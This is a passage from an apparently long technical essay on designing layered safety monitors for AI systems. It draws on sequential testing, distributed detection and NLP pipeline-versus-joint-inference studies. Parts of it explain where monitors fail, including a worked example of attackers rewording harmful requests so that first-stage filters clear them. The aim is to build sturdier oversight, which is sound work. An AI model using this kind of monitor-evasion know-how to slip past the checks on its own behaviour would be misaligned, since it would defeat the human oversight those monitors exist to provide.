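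Wald's test and a cascade both aim to use little effort on easy items. However, an ordinary cascade can clear an item early but can flag one only at the end, and it discards the earlier scores. A company can't copy Wald's test exactly, mainly because it has only a few monitors to run on an item, whereas the test assumes an unlimited supply of independent observations.

The test's optimality also depends on having only two possibilities, each with a known distribution. According to Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Sequential probability ratio test*, the optimality doesn't extend to other cases, where the test may take longer on average than a fixed-size one. For example, a request halfway between the harmless and harmful distributions would keep the running ratio drifting between the thresholds.

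### What a short message can carry

Engineers faced a version of this problem when they connected radar and sonar sensors that could not send all their data to one place. In distributed detection, each sensor makes its own observation and sends a short message, often a single yes or no, to another sensor or to a centre that makes the final decision. A tandem is a chain in which each sensor combines its own observation with the message from the previous sensor.

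In *Decentralized Detection*, Tsitsiklis reviews the main results and traces the subject back to Tenney and Sandell. In 1981, they studied two sensors that send yes/no messages and proved that if the observations are conditionally independent, each sensor should apply a threshold to its own likelihood ratio. Later work extended this to more sensors, longer messages, sensors arranged in tandem and the Neyman–Pearson version of the problem.

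The right threshold for each sensor depends on the thresholds of the others, so the designer has to set them together. Testing monitors one at a time can therefore be misleading. Tsitsiklis points out that the best message for the whole system can be a very poor decision when judged alone. For example, the first classifier in the Viola–Jones face detector passed 40% of the squares without a face, so it would look useless as a face detector.

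A tandem can also make better use of a yes/no verdict than a cascade. Viswanathan and Varshney (1997), in *Distributed Detection With Multiple Sensors*, describe the best two-sensor chain. The second sensor has two thresholds, and the first sensor's verdict determines which one applies. In the two-score example, the first monitor would flag scores above about 1.5. The second would need a score of 1.2 to block a flagged item, but 2.9 to block an unflagged one.

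That design misses 39% of harmful items, compared with 42% for the best cascade that passes on only a verdict. The three-point improvement comes from harmful items that the first monitor cleared and the second caught. To catch them, the second monitor has to check every item, so the design gives up the cascade's savings and still misses more harmful items than a cascade that keeps the first monitor's score.

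Short messages can recover much of the loss. Tsitsiklis cites numerical work in which four or five possible messages were sometimes enough to come very close to the performance of a centre that received all the evidence. By analogy, a filter that reported one of five levels of suspicion might do nearly as well as one that passed on its exact score.

The best position for the better of two monitors can depend on the base rate. Tsitsiklis describes an example in which one of two sensors catches at least as much as the other at every false-alarm rate. Total errors are lowest with that sensor last at some base rates and first at others. Viswanathan and Varshney found no general result on ordering.

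The best-known negative result is about very long tandems with yes/no messages. Suppose the likelihood ratio of any single observation lies between 1/B and B for some number B, so that no sensor has overwhelming evidence. Then the last sensor's error rate never falls below some fixed positive level, however long the chain gets. A yes/no message doesn't distinguish a verdict that fifty sensors support from one that rests on a single observation, so later sensors can't readily overturn wrong verdicts without also overturning correct ones.

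When the same sensors all report directly to a centre, the error rate instead falls exponentially as the number of sensors grows. With normally distributed observations, which can occasionally provide overwhelming evidence, the error rate of a tandem can also approach zero as it gets longer, though generally more slowly.

The trouble comes from adding ever more links to a single chain. AI monitoring systems have only a few stages, so this is not an argument against a three-stage system. With only two sensors, the best tandem is at least as good as having both report to a centre that has no evidence of its own, because the second sensor can make the final decision itself. Tay, Tsitsiklis and Win (*Data Fusion Trees for Detection*, 2008) proved that in branching networks, misses at a fixed false-alarm rate still fall exponentially as sensors are added, as long as the number of steps between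 any sensor and the final decision stays bounded.

### What has to be true for the theory to apply

Most of these distributed-detection results require conditional independence, which is doubtful for two language models reading the same conversation. Without it, the best rules may no longer be thresholds on the strength of the evidence. In an example from Tsitsiklis, two sensors see the same number from 1 to 4, and a higher number is stronger evidence. If one sensor reports whether the number is in {1, 2} and the other whether it is in {1, 3}, the centre can work out the number exactly. Two thresholds can't do this because they split the four numbers into at most three groups. Without conditional independence, finding the best rules is also NP-complete, even for two sensors with yes/no messages, so a fast general method is unlikely to exist.

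The Neyman–Pearson lemma holds without independence, but it assumes the true distributions p₀ and p₁ are known. A company has to estimate them, and examples of serious harm are rare. Suppose it sorts each monitor's scores into ten bands. Describing how harmful items are distributed takes ten proportions for one monitor, but a hundred for two monitors together. With 52 harmful examples, the number of overeager actions in Anthropic's test of auto mode, at least 48 of the hundred combinations would be empty. Assuming independence reduces the hundred proportions to twenty, but if the two scores partly reflect the same evidence, adding them counts that evidence twice. The lemma's guarantee therefore doesn't cover a joint model trained on limited data, and trained joint models sometimes do worse than pipelines.

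If the company knows the distributions only within certain limits, it can design for the worst case. *Robust Decentralized Detection and Social Learning in Tandem Networks* (2015) proves that thresholds on a likelihood ratio are still the best choice for a tandem in this situation. The company has to compute the ratio from the least favourable pair of distributions within the limits, which is roughly the pair that is hardest to tell apart.

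Yes/no verdicts have an advantage when the estimates are poor. Viswanathan and Varshney note that engineers working with radio receivers sometimes choose to reduce each signal to a yes or no, because the combined rule is then more reliable when conditions change. In the two-score example, suppose a fault gives one harmless item in a hundred an extremely high second score. Adding the scores would flag all of those items and double the false-alarm rate to 2%. Requiring both monitors to flag an item would raise the rate only to 1.1%, because the first monitor would clear nine in ten of the affected items.

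The lemma also assumes that the population of harmful items is fixed, but people who misuse AI systems reword requests that fail. Suppose attackers found a phrasing that gave harmful requests the same first scores as harmless ones, and the company kept its thresholds. The sum would then miss 82% of those requests, and the rule requiring both flags would miss 92%. Blocking on either flag would miss 71%, although it was worse than the other two rules before the attack.

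## Where has joint inference beaten pipelines?

The theoretical advantage of combining evidence needs testing in practice because designers have to estimate how the evidence is distributed. Researchers in language processing began to test it in the 2000s. Their programs analysed text in a pipeline. One stage might label each word as a noun, verb and so on, the next would work out the grammar, and a third would use the grammar to determine who did what to whom. Each stage passed on only its best answer, which the next stage treated as correct. Joint inference works out the answers to several stages together, so that evidence about one can change the answer to another.

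These programs are now outdated. *Revisiting Semantic Role Labeling* (Youm, Jones and Dorr, 2026) describes how the field moved over two decades from grammar-based systems to neural networks and then to large language models. Designers still have to choose between pipelines and joint inference, however. In *LLMs Can Also Do Well!*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to label who did what in a sentence. The model first finds the verbs, then finds and labels the other parts of the sentence in a single step, which limits the errors passed along.

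### Sampling at every stage

Finkel, Manning and Ng (2006), in *Solving the Problem of Cascading Errors*, kept the pipeline but stopped each stage from committing to one answer. They treated the pipeline as a Bayesian network, a set of variables in which the probability of each depends only on the variables that feed into it. With two stages, a parser that works out the grammar and a labeller that uses the resulting parse, the probability of a final label is

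P(label) = Σ P(parse) × P(label | parse),

where the sum runs over every possible parse. A long sentence has far too many parses to add up, so Finkel and colleagues approximated the sum:

1. Draw a parse at random according to the parser's probabilities, so that a parse with a probability of 30% comes up in about 30% of draws.
2. Run the next stage on that parse and draw its label in the same way.
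3. Repeat many times and return the final label that came up most often.

In an invented example, a first monitor gives a request a 60% chance of being coursework and a 40% chance of being an attempt to grow a pathogen. A second monitor puts the chance of harm at 5% if the request is coursework and 90% if it is not. An ordinary pipeline passes on only "coursework", so its final estimate is 5%. Sampling accounts for both possibilities and gives 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.9, or 39%.

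A majority vote would still clear this request, because 39% is less than half. A company worried about misses would set a lower threshold for the share of harmful votes needed to flag an item. But low thresholds require many samples. If an item has a 1% chance of being harmful, 25 samples will contain no harmful vote 78% of the time.

Finkel and colleagues tested the method on semantic role labelling, which means marking, for example, who sold what, when and where. Core roles include the seller and the thing sold, while the full set adds details such as time and place. The team measured performance by F-measure (F1), the harmonic mean of recall and precision, where precision is the share of the system's labels that are correct.

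| Test text | Single best parse | 50 best parses | 50 sampled parses |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Newspaper, core roles | 78.5 | 79.2 | 79.2 |
| Newspaper, all roles | 76.6 | 77.2 | 77.3 |
| Brown corpus, core roles | 68.0 | 69.1 | 69.2 |
| Brown corpus, all roles | 63.4 | 64.7 | 64.6 |

Sampling raised F-measure by 0.7 to 1.3 points over the single best parse. The gains were larger on the Brown corpus, probably because the parser was trained on newspaper text and its first choice was less reliable elsewhere. On newspaper text with all roles counted, nearly all the improvement came from fewer wrong labels, and the system missed about 25% of roles with either method. In monitoring, that would mean fewer false alarms but about as many misses.

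Passing on the 50 best parses worked about as well as sampling. Finkel and colleagues still preferred sampling, partly because their parser's 50 best derivations contained only about 25 distinct parses. They also expected such lists to lose variety with each extra stage, but the experiment didn't test this because the pipeline had only two main stages.

Their other task was textual entailment, deciding whether one passage follows from another. Sampling raised accuracy from 59.1% to 60.9%, a difference of only 14 out of 800 pairs of passages. Guessing would score 50%. One step in this pipeline still passed on a single best answer because its scores were not probabilities and Finkel and colleagues saw no meaningful way to convert them. Many monitors' scores would be similarly hard to convert.

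### Passing a probability with the label

Bunescu (2008), in *Learning with Probabilistic Features for Improved Pipeline Models*, passed probabilities forward without sampling. A stage typically adds up weighted features of its input, such as "this word is a noun and the one it depends on is a verb". In an ordinary pipeline, a feature counts as 1 if it appears in the previous stage's best answer and 0 if it doesn't. Bunescu replaced these values with the probability that the feature is correct. If φ(x, y, z) is the list of feature values for input x, output y and earlier answer z, the new list is

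ψ(x, y) = Σ p(z | x) φ(x, y, z),

summed over all possible earlier answers z. The later stage then makes one decision from the averaged features, whereas Finkel and colleagues made many decisions and counted them.

The benefit was larger when the earlier stage was wrong more often. With a word labeller that was 96.25% accurate, the share of words the parser attached correctly rose only from 88.5% to 88.7%. Bunescu then used the parser's output to find mentions of people, measuring success by the area under the precision–recall curve. The score rose from 74.4 to 76.8 with features taken from the parse, which is less accurate than the word labels, but only from 76.5 to 77.0 with features based on nearby words and their labels.

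The full sum was too slow to compute for the mentions task, so Bunescu used only the features in the best answer and weighted each by its probability. Even adding just this measure of confidence to a single label gave a useful gain.

### When one record helps with another

In *Joint Inference in Information Extraction*, Poon and Domingos (2007) split academic references into author, title and venue (segmentation) and decided which references were to the same paper (matching). A pipeline segments each reference separately before matching, so it can't use a reference with clear punctuation to find where the title begins in a messier reference to the same paper.

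Their model consists of weighted rules, such as "neighbouring words usually belong to the same field". It gives a higher probability to combinations of answers that satisfy rules with a greater total weight. The table gives F-measures for segmentation on two collections, CiteSeer and Cora, using the better of two joint versions for each.

| References | Share of collection | Segmented separately | Joint inference |
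|---|---:|---:|---:|
| CiteSeer, all | 100% | 94.4 | 94.5 |
| CiteSeer, unclear title boundary | 9% | 91.7 | 94.3 |
| Cora, all | 100% | 98.2 | 98.4 |
| Cora, unclear title boundary | 21% | 97.6 | 98.8 |

The overall gains were tiny because most references were easy to segment on their own. Where the boundary was unclear, joint inference cut the error by 31% on CiteSeer and by half on Cora. An average over all traffic could similarly hide a useful gain from joint monitoring. Such a gain would be easier to detect with separate results for items where one part is ambiguous and another part could settle it.

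On CiteSeer, the better version took boundary hints from any reference that shared three consecutive words, whether or not the model judged the two references to be duplicates. In monitoring terms, its segmentation gain came from joint evidence and didn't require a joint decision. On Cora, where different papers often share phrases, hints worked slightly better when they were used only between matching references.

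### How a rare outcome can mislead a joint model

Poon and Domingos first simply merged their segmentation model with an existing matching model, and the result was poor. Few pairs of references match, so the merged model defaulted to "no match" without strong evidence of a match. It also had rules that inferred a match from the contents of the fields. These rules can work in reverse, so that when two references are not to the same paper, the words that look like a shared title may be judged not to be a title. The model could therefore reject a title that segmentation alone would have found.

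Harm is rare too, so a joint monitor could make the same mistake. Suppose one model is 90% sure that a reply contains dangerous instructions, and one exchange in a thousand is harmful. A designer merges these two judgments with a rule that dangerous instructions imply a harmful exchange, and makes any combination that breaks the rule 100 times less likely. The relative weights, again with invented numbers, are:

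| Dangerous instructions | Harmful exchange | Relative weight |
|---|---|---:|
| Yes | Yes | 9 × 1 × 100 = 900 |
| Yes | No | 9 × 999 × 1 = 8,991 |
| No | Yes | 1 × 1 × 100 = 100 |
| No | No | 1 × 999 × 100 = 99,900 |

The first two rows make up only 9% of the total, so the joint model's estimate of the chance that the reply contains dangerous instructions falls from 90% to 9%. It estimates a 0.9% chance that the exchange is harmful. A one-way pipeline with the same rule would keep the 90% and estimate the chance of harm at 8.2%. At a 5% threshold, the pipeline would flag the exchange and the joint model would clear it.

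The joint model goes wrong because it counts the rarity of dangerous instructions again when the 90% already reflects it. Training the model on enough harmful examples could correct the weights, but such examples are scarce. Poon and Domingos instead built a narrower link between the tasks, comparing only strings that looked like titles, began with the same three words and ended with the same word, and had punctuation marking each boundary in at least one of the references. A monitoring company could similarly let a specific finding raise its estimate of harm without letting the usual assumption of harmlessness lower its confidence in the finding.

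### Inference in both directions

Earlier work on the same problem sent information back only once. In *An Integrated, Conditional Model of Information Extraction and Coreference*, first presented in 2004, Wellner, McCallum and colleagues (2012) passed several likely segmentations of each reference to the matching stage, then used the matches to revise the segmentations. This reduced matching errors by 25–35% and segmentation errors by 6–14%. Passing more segmentations didn't always improve matching. On one of the four test sets, the F-measure for matching was 97.2 with one segmentation, 94.8 with seven and 98.2 with nine.

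*Bi-directional Joint Inference for Entity Resolution and Segmentation Using Imperatively-Defined Factor Graphs* (Singh, Schultz and McCallum, 2009) describes a program that lets information flow both ways between the two tasks throughout. The program starts with a rough guess at both tasks and considers 750,000 small changes, such as moving a reference to another group or extending a title by a word. It scores each change using features of both tasks and is more likely to keep changes that raise the score. A better segmentation can therefore lead to a new match, which can lead to a better segmentation of another reference.

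On Cora, joint inference raised the F-measure from 98.5 to 98.7 for segmentation and from 96.2 to 96.7 for matching, compared with running each task alone. The share of papers whose references the program grouped exactly right increased more, from 86.0% to 94.6%.

The joint program missed 1.8% of the matching pairs, down from 4.6%, but the share of declared matches that were wrong rose from 2.9% to 4.7%. The program may therefore have missed fewer pairs partly because it declared matches more readily, much as a monitor misses less when its threshold is lower.

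The separate matching program was also a weak comparison, because it worked from unsegmented references, whereas a real pipeline would have split them into fields first. Singh and colleagues therefore tested pipelines that alternated between segmentation and matching, with the same total number of proposed changes. The joint program had a higher average F-measure on both tasks than any of these pipelines, although segmentation improved as the pipelines alternated more often.

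### A second stage that deleted correct labels

Many later joint models don't pass probabilities between stages. The survey *Event Extraction in Large Language Model* (2025) describes neural networks that learn several tasks at once using shared internal features, so no stage has to produce a final answer for the next.

*Who Argues What?* (La Cava, Monea and Greco, 2026) compares a joint model with pipelines on transcripts of 44 US presidential and vice-presidential debates. The joint model is a language model with 7 billion parameters, trained to copy out each speaker's turn while inserting two kinds of tag in one pass. Argument tags mark claims and the premises that support them, and entity tags mark things such as people, places and laws. The pipelines use two models of the same size, one for each kind of tag, and the second works on the first one's tagged text.

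A word counted as correct only if both its argument label and its entity label were right. When scored only on where the tags begin and end, the joint model had an F-measure of 64.4, while the pipeline had 50.6 with arguments first and 41.5 with entities first. Most of the difference between the joint model and the better pipeline was in recall (63.8% against 49.8%). Their precision was similar, at 65.0% and 63.3%.

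The argument model, which ran second, often deleted correct tags that the entity model had inserted. In one example, the entity model correctly tagged Barack Obama and Mahmoud Ahmadinejad. The argument model then rewrote the sentence to mark the claim that mentioned Ahmadinejad, and removed the tag around his name. It kept the tag on Obama, whose name was outside the claim.

La Cava and colleagues explain that the pipeline's second model had never seen tagged text in training, so part of the joint model's advantage comes from a badly prepared second stage. They didn't compare the joint model with a pipeline trained on tagged text, or with two models that each tag the original transcript before a program merges the results. In the latter setup, the second model couldn't delete the first model's tags.

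Learning both tasks together did little for the argument task. The joint model scored 74.5 on arguments, compared with 73.6 for a model trained only on arguments, and on a collection of essays the argument-only model scored slightly higher. The joint model helped more by avoiding errors introduced between stages than by improving the individual judgments.

A monitoring system risks the same damage if one model marks suspicious passages in a transcript and another rewrites or summarises the transcript for a reviewer. If the second model dropped a mark, the reviewer could not tell that the passage had ever been suspicious. Storing each stage's findings separately from the transcript would prevent a later stage from deleting them by accident.

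### From one label to full joint inference

The methods differ in how much uncertainty passes between stages. The table lists them from least to most, with a possible monitoring counterpart for each.

| What passes between stages | Monitoring counterpart |
|---|---|
| The single best label | The filter passes on only its flag |
| The best label and its probability | The filter passes on its score with the flag |
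| A list of likely answers with probabilities | The filter passes on several readings of a request, and the next monitor judges the reply under each |
| Samples from all possible answers | The chain runs many times on sampled verdicts, and the company flags the item if enough runs end in "harmful" |
| Information in both directions | The system judges topic, intent and harm together and revises each judgment in light of the others |

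Passing on more of the earlier stage's uncertainty did not reliably improve accuracy. Passing on 50 parses worked as well as sampling, and adding just one probability to each feature improved results by more than two points where the earlier stage was weak. A company whose filter passes on only a flag could therefore sensibly start by passing on the score as well.

Researchers have revived the more elaborate methods for systems made of several language models. *Runtime Uncertainty Monitoring for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems Using Bayesian Networks* (2026) models a multi-agent workflow as a Bayesian network in which each variable represents the success of one task. It estimates the uncertainty of the whole workflow from the probabilities of the words the agents generate. The survey *Uncertainty Propagation in LLM-Based Systems* (2026) describes how a result based on weak evidence can enter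 an agent's stored records and become a basis for later decisions.

The language pipelines run every stage on every sentence, so a later stage can always use the earlier stage's uncertainty. A monitoring cascade runs its later stages only on escalated items, so passing on scores or samples can improve the verdict only on those items.

The filter's uncertainty can still help decide which items to escalate. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) describes a safety pipeline that sends an item to the next stage when its score s is close to the middle of the scale, |s − 0.5| < δ. The margin has to suit the threshold. On a dataset of toxic messages, the best threshold was 0.15, so a margin of 0.15 around it escalated everything from 0 to 0.30, which was most of the data. A margin of 0.05 would have escalated only scores between 0.10 and 0.20.

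Two-way inference would require a larger change, because the system would have to keep cleared items and judge them again when later evidence arrived. If a user's tenth message revealed the purpose of the first nine, the system could then flag those nine. By then the user would already have the replies, so the company could not block them, but it could investigate the account and limit further harm.

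## Where have pipelines beaten joint models?

Poon and Domingos's first merged model disappointed, and so have other joint models. Separate models have sometimes done better than a single model that makes all the judgments, even though each later stage inherited the mistakes of the one before. The example closest to AI monitoring is *Cascading versus Joint Modeling for Hierarchical Offensive Language Detection* (Ren, Zhao and Sun, 2026), which compares the two approaches.

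### Three models or one for offensive posts

Ren and colleagues used 13,203 English tweets with labels at up to three levels. The first label records whether a tweet is offensive. Offensive tweets have a second label for whether the abuse has an identifiable target, and tweets with a target have a third label for whether the target is an individual, a group or something else.

Their cascade uses three copies of BERT, a language model that is small by current standards, and each copy is trained on a different question. A post reaches the second model only if the first classifies it as offensive, and the third only if the second detects a target. The joint model has a single BERT encoder, which turns the post into a list of numbers, and three small classifiers that all take those numbers as input.

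The table gives macro-F1 scores, multiplied by 100. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the F-measures for each class, so a rare class counts as much as a common one. Ren and colleagues trained each design once for the comparison. They also trained the separate models five times for their main results, and the last column gives the average and standard deviation of those runs.

| Question | Separate models | Joint model | Lead | Separate models, five runs |
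|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Offensive? | 79.4 | 78.0 | 1.4 | 79.5 ± 0.4 |
| Targeted? | 70.9 | 63.8 | 7.1 | 71.6 ± 3.7 |
| What kind of target? | 59.0 | 58.3 | 0.7 | 55.7 ± 2.0 |

The 7.1-point lead is uncertain. If the joint model's scores vary as much between runs as those of the separate models, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 5 points. The test set for this question also has only 27 untargeted posts, and half the score depends on them, so recognising about five more would raise the score by roughly 7 points. On the third question, the separate models had an unusually good run, and their five-run average is 2.6 points below the joint model's score.

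The separate models have 328.5 million parameters in total and take 12.4 milliseconds per post, while the joint model has 109.5 million and takes 7.4. The separate models have three times as many parameters but take only about 1.7 times as long, probably because most posts never reach the later models. With a third of posts offensive and 88% of those targeted, an error-free cascade would run the first model on every post, the second on 33% and the third on 29%, for an average of about 1.6 models per post. If one post in a thousand were offensive, the average would be barely more than one.

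The scores in the table also leave out the main weakness of a cascade, which is that the first model can wrongly filter out posts the second model should receive. Each question has its own test set, containing only posts that belong at that level, so these errors don't affect the second model's scores. The comparison therefore measures the benefit of training models separately, but not the harm from filtering one model's input through another.

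### How many errors start at the first stage

To measure that effect, Ren and colleagues ran the full cascade on 1,321 validation posts and counted a post as correct only if its labels were right at every level. The cascade got 71.7% of posts right and about 374 wrong. They report that 19.6% of all errors began at the first stage, which would be 73 posts.

This is hard to reconcile with the first model's score. Its macro-F1 on the validation set averaged about 0.77, which implies that it mislabels roughly 20% of posts, or about 260. If it made only 73 mistakes, it would score about 0.94. Every post it mislabels also counts as wrong in the end-to-end test, so the first model should account for far more than a fifth of the errors.

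The 19.6% may be a share of all posts. That would be 259 posts, close to the number the macro-F1 implies, and the first stage would then account for about 69% of the errors. Alternatively, the figure might count only the offensive posts the first model missed, not its false alarms. But most of the first model's errors on the official test set were misses, so leaving out the false alarms might not close the gap. Since it is unclear what Ren and colleagues counted, the one-fifth figure is not a safe estimate of the damage a first filter does.

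### Interference between tasks

Ren and colleagues attribute the joint model's lower scores to its shared encoder. The model learns by reducing a single loss, a number that measures how wrong its answers are:

L = L₁ + m₂L₂ + m₃L₃.

Here L₁, L₂ and L₃ are the losses on the three questions. The switch m₂ is 1 for offensive posts and 0 for the rest, and m₃ is 1 only for posts with a target. Each training step adjusts the encoder's weights to reduce the total loss. If reducing L₁ alone would raise a weight by 3 and reducing L₂ alone would lower it by 1, the weight rises by 2, which may make the encoder worse at the second question. Researchers call this interference, or negative transfer.

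A question with more training examples has more influence on the encoder. All 11,882 training posts contribute to the first loss, but only about 4,000 contribute to the second. *Multi-Task Learning for Metal Alloy Property Prediction* (2025) lists this imbalance among the causes of negative transfer, along with tasks that need different internal features.

According to Ren and colleagues, interference is worst on the task with the most unequal classes, which in their data is the second question, with 7.5 targeted posts for every untargeted one. The third question fits this explanation less well. The joint model lost only 0.7 points on it, although it has the fewest training posts and its smallest class is slightly rarer, at 10.3% of the posts with a third label against 11.8% for untargeted posts on the second question. The separate models' greater total size may also explain some of their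 lead.

A shared model also has to stop training on all its tasks at the same time. *HUMAID-NER* (2026) describes a model that finds names in tweets about disasters and classifies the tweets by event. The classification score peaked at 0.748 after three passes through the training data and fell to 0.734 by the fifteenth, while the name-finding score didn't fall. With two models, each could have stopped at its own best point. The experiment didn't measure whether the two tasks required conflicting changes to the weights, so the decline could be due to ordinary overfitting or to interference between the tasks.

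Sharing a model helps with some tasks. In *CrashChat* (2025), joint training on six tasks for videos of traffic crashes improved results on the four language tasks, such as describing a crash and explaining its cause, but harmed results on the two perception tasks. *Kungfupanda at SemEval-2020 Task 12* (2020) reports that a joint model using no outside data came close to the best results of its time on the tweets that Ren and colleagues used. A monitoring company would have to test which of its judgments benefit from a shared model.

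### When a confident score is wrong

Joint inference can also fail when the models don't share an encoder. Sutton and McCallum (2005), in *Joint Parsing and Semantic Role Labeling*, tried to choose a sentence's grammar and its semantic roles together. Their parser listed an average of 176 possible parses per sentence, and a second model labelled the roles in each. The system then picked the parse and set of roles with the highest value of

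P(parse)ᵅ × P(roles | parse)¹⁻ᵅ.

The F-measure for roles was 63.9 with α = 1, where the system uses the parser's first choice. It fell to 56.9 with equal weights, and no other value of α beat 63.9.

Sutton and McCallum found that bad parses often got high scores from the role labeller. A bad parse contains many word groups that obviously play no role, so the labeller rejects them confidently. Suppose a good parse has a probability of 0.60 and requires eight role decisions, each with 90% confidence. Its combined score is 0.60 × 0.9⁸, or 0.26. A bad parse with a probability of 0.35 and eight easy rejections at 99% confidence scores higher, at 0.35 × 0.99⁸, or 0.32.

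The lists did contain better parses. Someone who knew the correct roles could have picked parses that gave an F-measure of 74.2. A model trained to choose among the parses reached only 63.6, though it was trained on fewer sentences. Sutton and McCallum suggested adding up the probability of each set of roles over all the parses, so that one bad parse wouldn't determine the result. Their first attempt failed too, but a year later Finkel and colleagues published a sampling method that approximates such a sum, and it improved on the single best parse.

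Joint scoring in a monitoring system carries the same risk. If a company multiplies the probabilities from separately trained monitors, a monitor that is confident for a bad reason can outweigh one that is right. The company would need to check the combined score on labelled items before relying on it.

### Reading the sentence twice

By 2020, joint models dominated the task of finding entities in a text and the relations between them. Given a sentence that introduces MORPA as a parser, for example, a program has to identify "MORPA" and "parser" as methods and work out that MORPA is a kind of parser. *A Frustratingly Easy Approach for Entity and Relation Extraction* (Zhong and Chen, 2020) returned to a pipeline of two separately trained models. The pipeline beat the best earlier joint models on relations by 1.7 to 2.8 points of F-measure on three datasets.

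The first model finds the entities. For each pair, the program inserts markers into the original sentence to show each entity's position and type. The second model then reads the marked sentence from scratch.

Sharing an encoder between the two tasks lowered the F-measure from 88.8 to 87.7 for entities and from 64.8 to 64.4 for relations. The markers had a larger effect, raising the relation score from 61.6 to 64.2 compared with features that described each entity separately. Much of the pipeline's success therefore came from how the second model used the first model's output.

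The pipeline still suffered from errors passed between stages. When Zhong and Chen gave the second model the correct entities, its score rose from 64.2 to 72.6. They tried to recover some of this loss by passing on many more candidate entities, enough to cover 96.7% of the true relations, but the scores didn't improve significantly. The extra candidates let the second model examine relations it would otherwise have missed, but also gave it many more wrong pairs to reject.

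Giving both models the surrounding sentences raised the F-measure on one dataset from 88.7 to 90.1 for entities and from 66.7 to 67.7 for relations. In monitoring terms, this pipeline benefited from joint evidence but did better without a joint model.

### Speech translation

A program can translate speech by transcribing it and then translating the transcript, or it can translate directly from the audio. Speech researchers call the first design a cascade, although both steps run on every recording. *Hearing to Translate* (Papi, Garcia Gilabert and colleagues, 2025) compared 12 cascades with four direct translation models and six speech language models (large language models that accept audio).

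The pipelines were the most reliable overall, although the best speech language models matched or beat them in several conditions. Human judges gave one of the top pipelines an average of 81.7 out of 100, compared with 80.4 for a leading speech language model and 78.3 for a direct model. These averages come from just 60 items for each of eight language pairs.

The pipelines and speech models in the overall comparison also used different language models, so Papi and colleagues built four pipelines around Qwen3, the language model inside the speech model Qwen3-Omni. Qwen3-Omni scored higher than the best of the four on five of seven tests with ordinary speech, by at most 1.4 points. They cite a rule of thumb that human judges agree with the ranking 90% of the time when the gap is 2 points. At least some of the pipelines' overall advantage therefore came from their components. A pipeline's designer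 can combine the best transcriber with the best translator, and *MLLP-VRAIN UPV system for the IWSLT 2026 Simultaneous Speech Translation task* (2026) gives this flexibility as one reason for choosing a pipeline.

Billa (2026), in *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis*, explains when the two designs should perform equally well. Let A be the audio, T the transcript and Y the correct answer to some question about the recording. The loss from working with the transcript alone is

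Δ = I(A; Y) − I(T; Y),

where I measures how much one variable reveals about another. If Δ is close to zero, a speech model and a pipeline with the same language model should give the same answers and make the same mistakes. One speech model, Ultravox, came close to this on news stories. When it and its matching pipeline both got the topic wrong, they chose the same wrong topic 96% of the time.

In Billa's tests, a pipeline recognised emotion more accurately than the three open-weight speech models, even though a transcript leaves out the tone of voice. The pipeline, which used a different language model, was right 52% of the time, against 30% to 44% for the speech models. Ultravox's activations contained information about pitch and loudness, but the model made little use of it, since erasing it lowered accuracy on emotions only from 40.8% to 37.7%.

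The two studies had different results for background noise. Papi and colleagues found speech language models generally more robust, because transcribers often invented text in noisy recordings and the translator couldn't check it against the audio. In Billa's tests, the pipelines lost less accuracy. The difference may come from the tasks, since Billa's noisy tests involved identifying a topic or sentiment or answering a multiple-choice question. A few wrong words in a transcript can leave those answers unchanged but still make a translation less accurate.

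Other recent results favour direct systems. *NaijaS2ST* (2026) reports that they beat pipelines at translating speech in Nigerian languages, and cites transcription errors that compound during translation. In *Benchmarking Speech-to-Speech Translation Models* (2026), Qwen3-Omni scored 0.880 for translation into English, while a two-stage pipeline scored 0.861 and a three-stage one 0.852. These systems did not share a language model, so the scores don't isolate the effect of the design.

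A speech translation pipeline can also pass on more than one transcript. In *When End-to-End is Overkill*, Min, Hu and colleagues (2025) kept the two models separate but gave the translator several candidate transcripts and features of the original audio, which let it correct some of the transcriber's mistakes.

### Right parts, wrong combination

A model can also answer each part of a question correctly and fail when it has to combine them. Abtahi and Maksud (2026), in *ROLECUE*, tested this with 192 generated images in which a person in red does something to a person in blue, or the reverse. They paired each image with sentences in six languages and asked models three questions:

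- Who is performing the action in the image?
- Who is performing it according to the sentence?
- Does the sentence match the image?

InternVL3.5-8B had the largest gap, on Japanese sentences that mention the person acted upon before the person acting. It was right 99.4% of the time about the image and 100% about the sentence, but only 54.5% about whether they matched, where guessing would score 50%. Abtahi and Maksud then compared the model's first two answers outside the model and declared a match if both answers named the same person. This pipeline was right 99.4% of the time.

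Most of the gap may come from a badly placed threshold. The model output "yes" for 99.4% of the matching pairs, but also for 90.3% of the mismatched ones. When Abtahi and Maksud set a new threshold using labelled examples of other actions, accuracy rose to 87.8%, closing about three-quarters of the 44.9-point gap without any change to the model. A company that compares a joint monitor with a pipeline should therefore tune both thresholds first.

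Telling a model to work out both roles before answering didn't reliably help. On one set of Japanese sentences, this instruction lowered Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy from 62.5% to 54.2%. But the model had to reply with a single letter, so the test doesn't show how it would do if it could write out its reasoning.

Not all models have this problem. Qwen3-VL-32B was nearly perfect throughout, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models generally scored high. But monitoring companies often use small models to save money, and small models are the most likely to have the problem.

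### What the successful pipelines had in common

The pipelines did well when the first stage's answer kept nearly everything the next stage needed. In ROLECUE, two colours are enough to decide whether the sentence matches. A transcript is usually enough to identify a topic. Zhong and Chen's second model could go back to the original sentence. But a filter's label of "biology" omits almost everything that distinguishes a student's revision from a request for help with a weapon, so the next monitor has to read the exchange itself.

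Each stage also had to be good at its own task. Qwen2.5-VL-32B identified who was acting in only 36.4% of German sentences that put the person acted upon first, and combining its separate answers couldn't correct those errors. Better components can also explain much of pipelines' success in speech translation.

The joint models that lost to pipelines often had a specific fault, such as an encoder shared between unequal tasks, unreliable probabilities or a poor threshold. Better training or calibration may fix some of these faults, so a pipeline that beat one joint model may not beat another.

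These results bear on how many models should share the judgments, but not on how much of the record each model should read. They also provide little evidence about letting an early monitor clear items for good. Zhong and Chen's scores include the relations lost when the first model missed an entity, but the speech pipelines and ROLECUE ran every stage on every item. A company could similarly train separate monitors for topic and harm, show both the whole exchange, and combine their scores before deciding. Running both on every exchange would cost more, but neither could clear an item alone.

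## What is lost when a stage sees only part of the record?

The successful pipelines mostly passed on what the next stage needed, but a monitoring stage often receives less information. A filter may read only the request, a step-by-step monitor only the latest action, and a reviewer only a summary.

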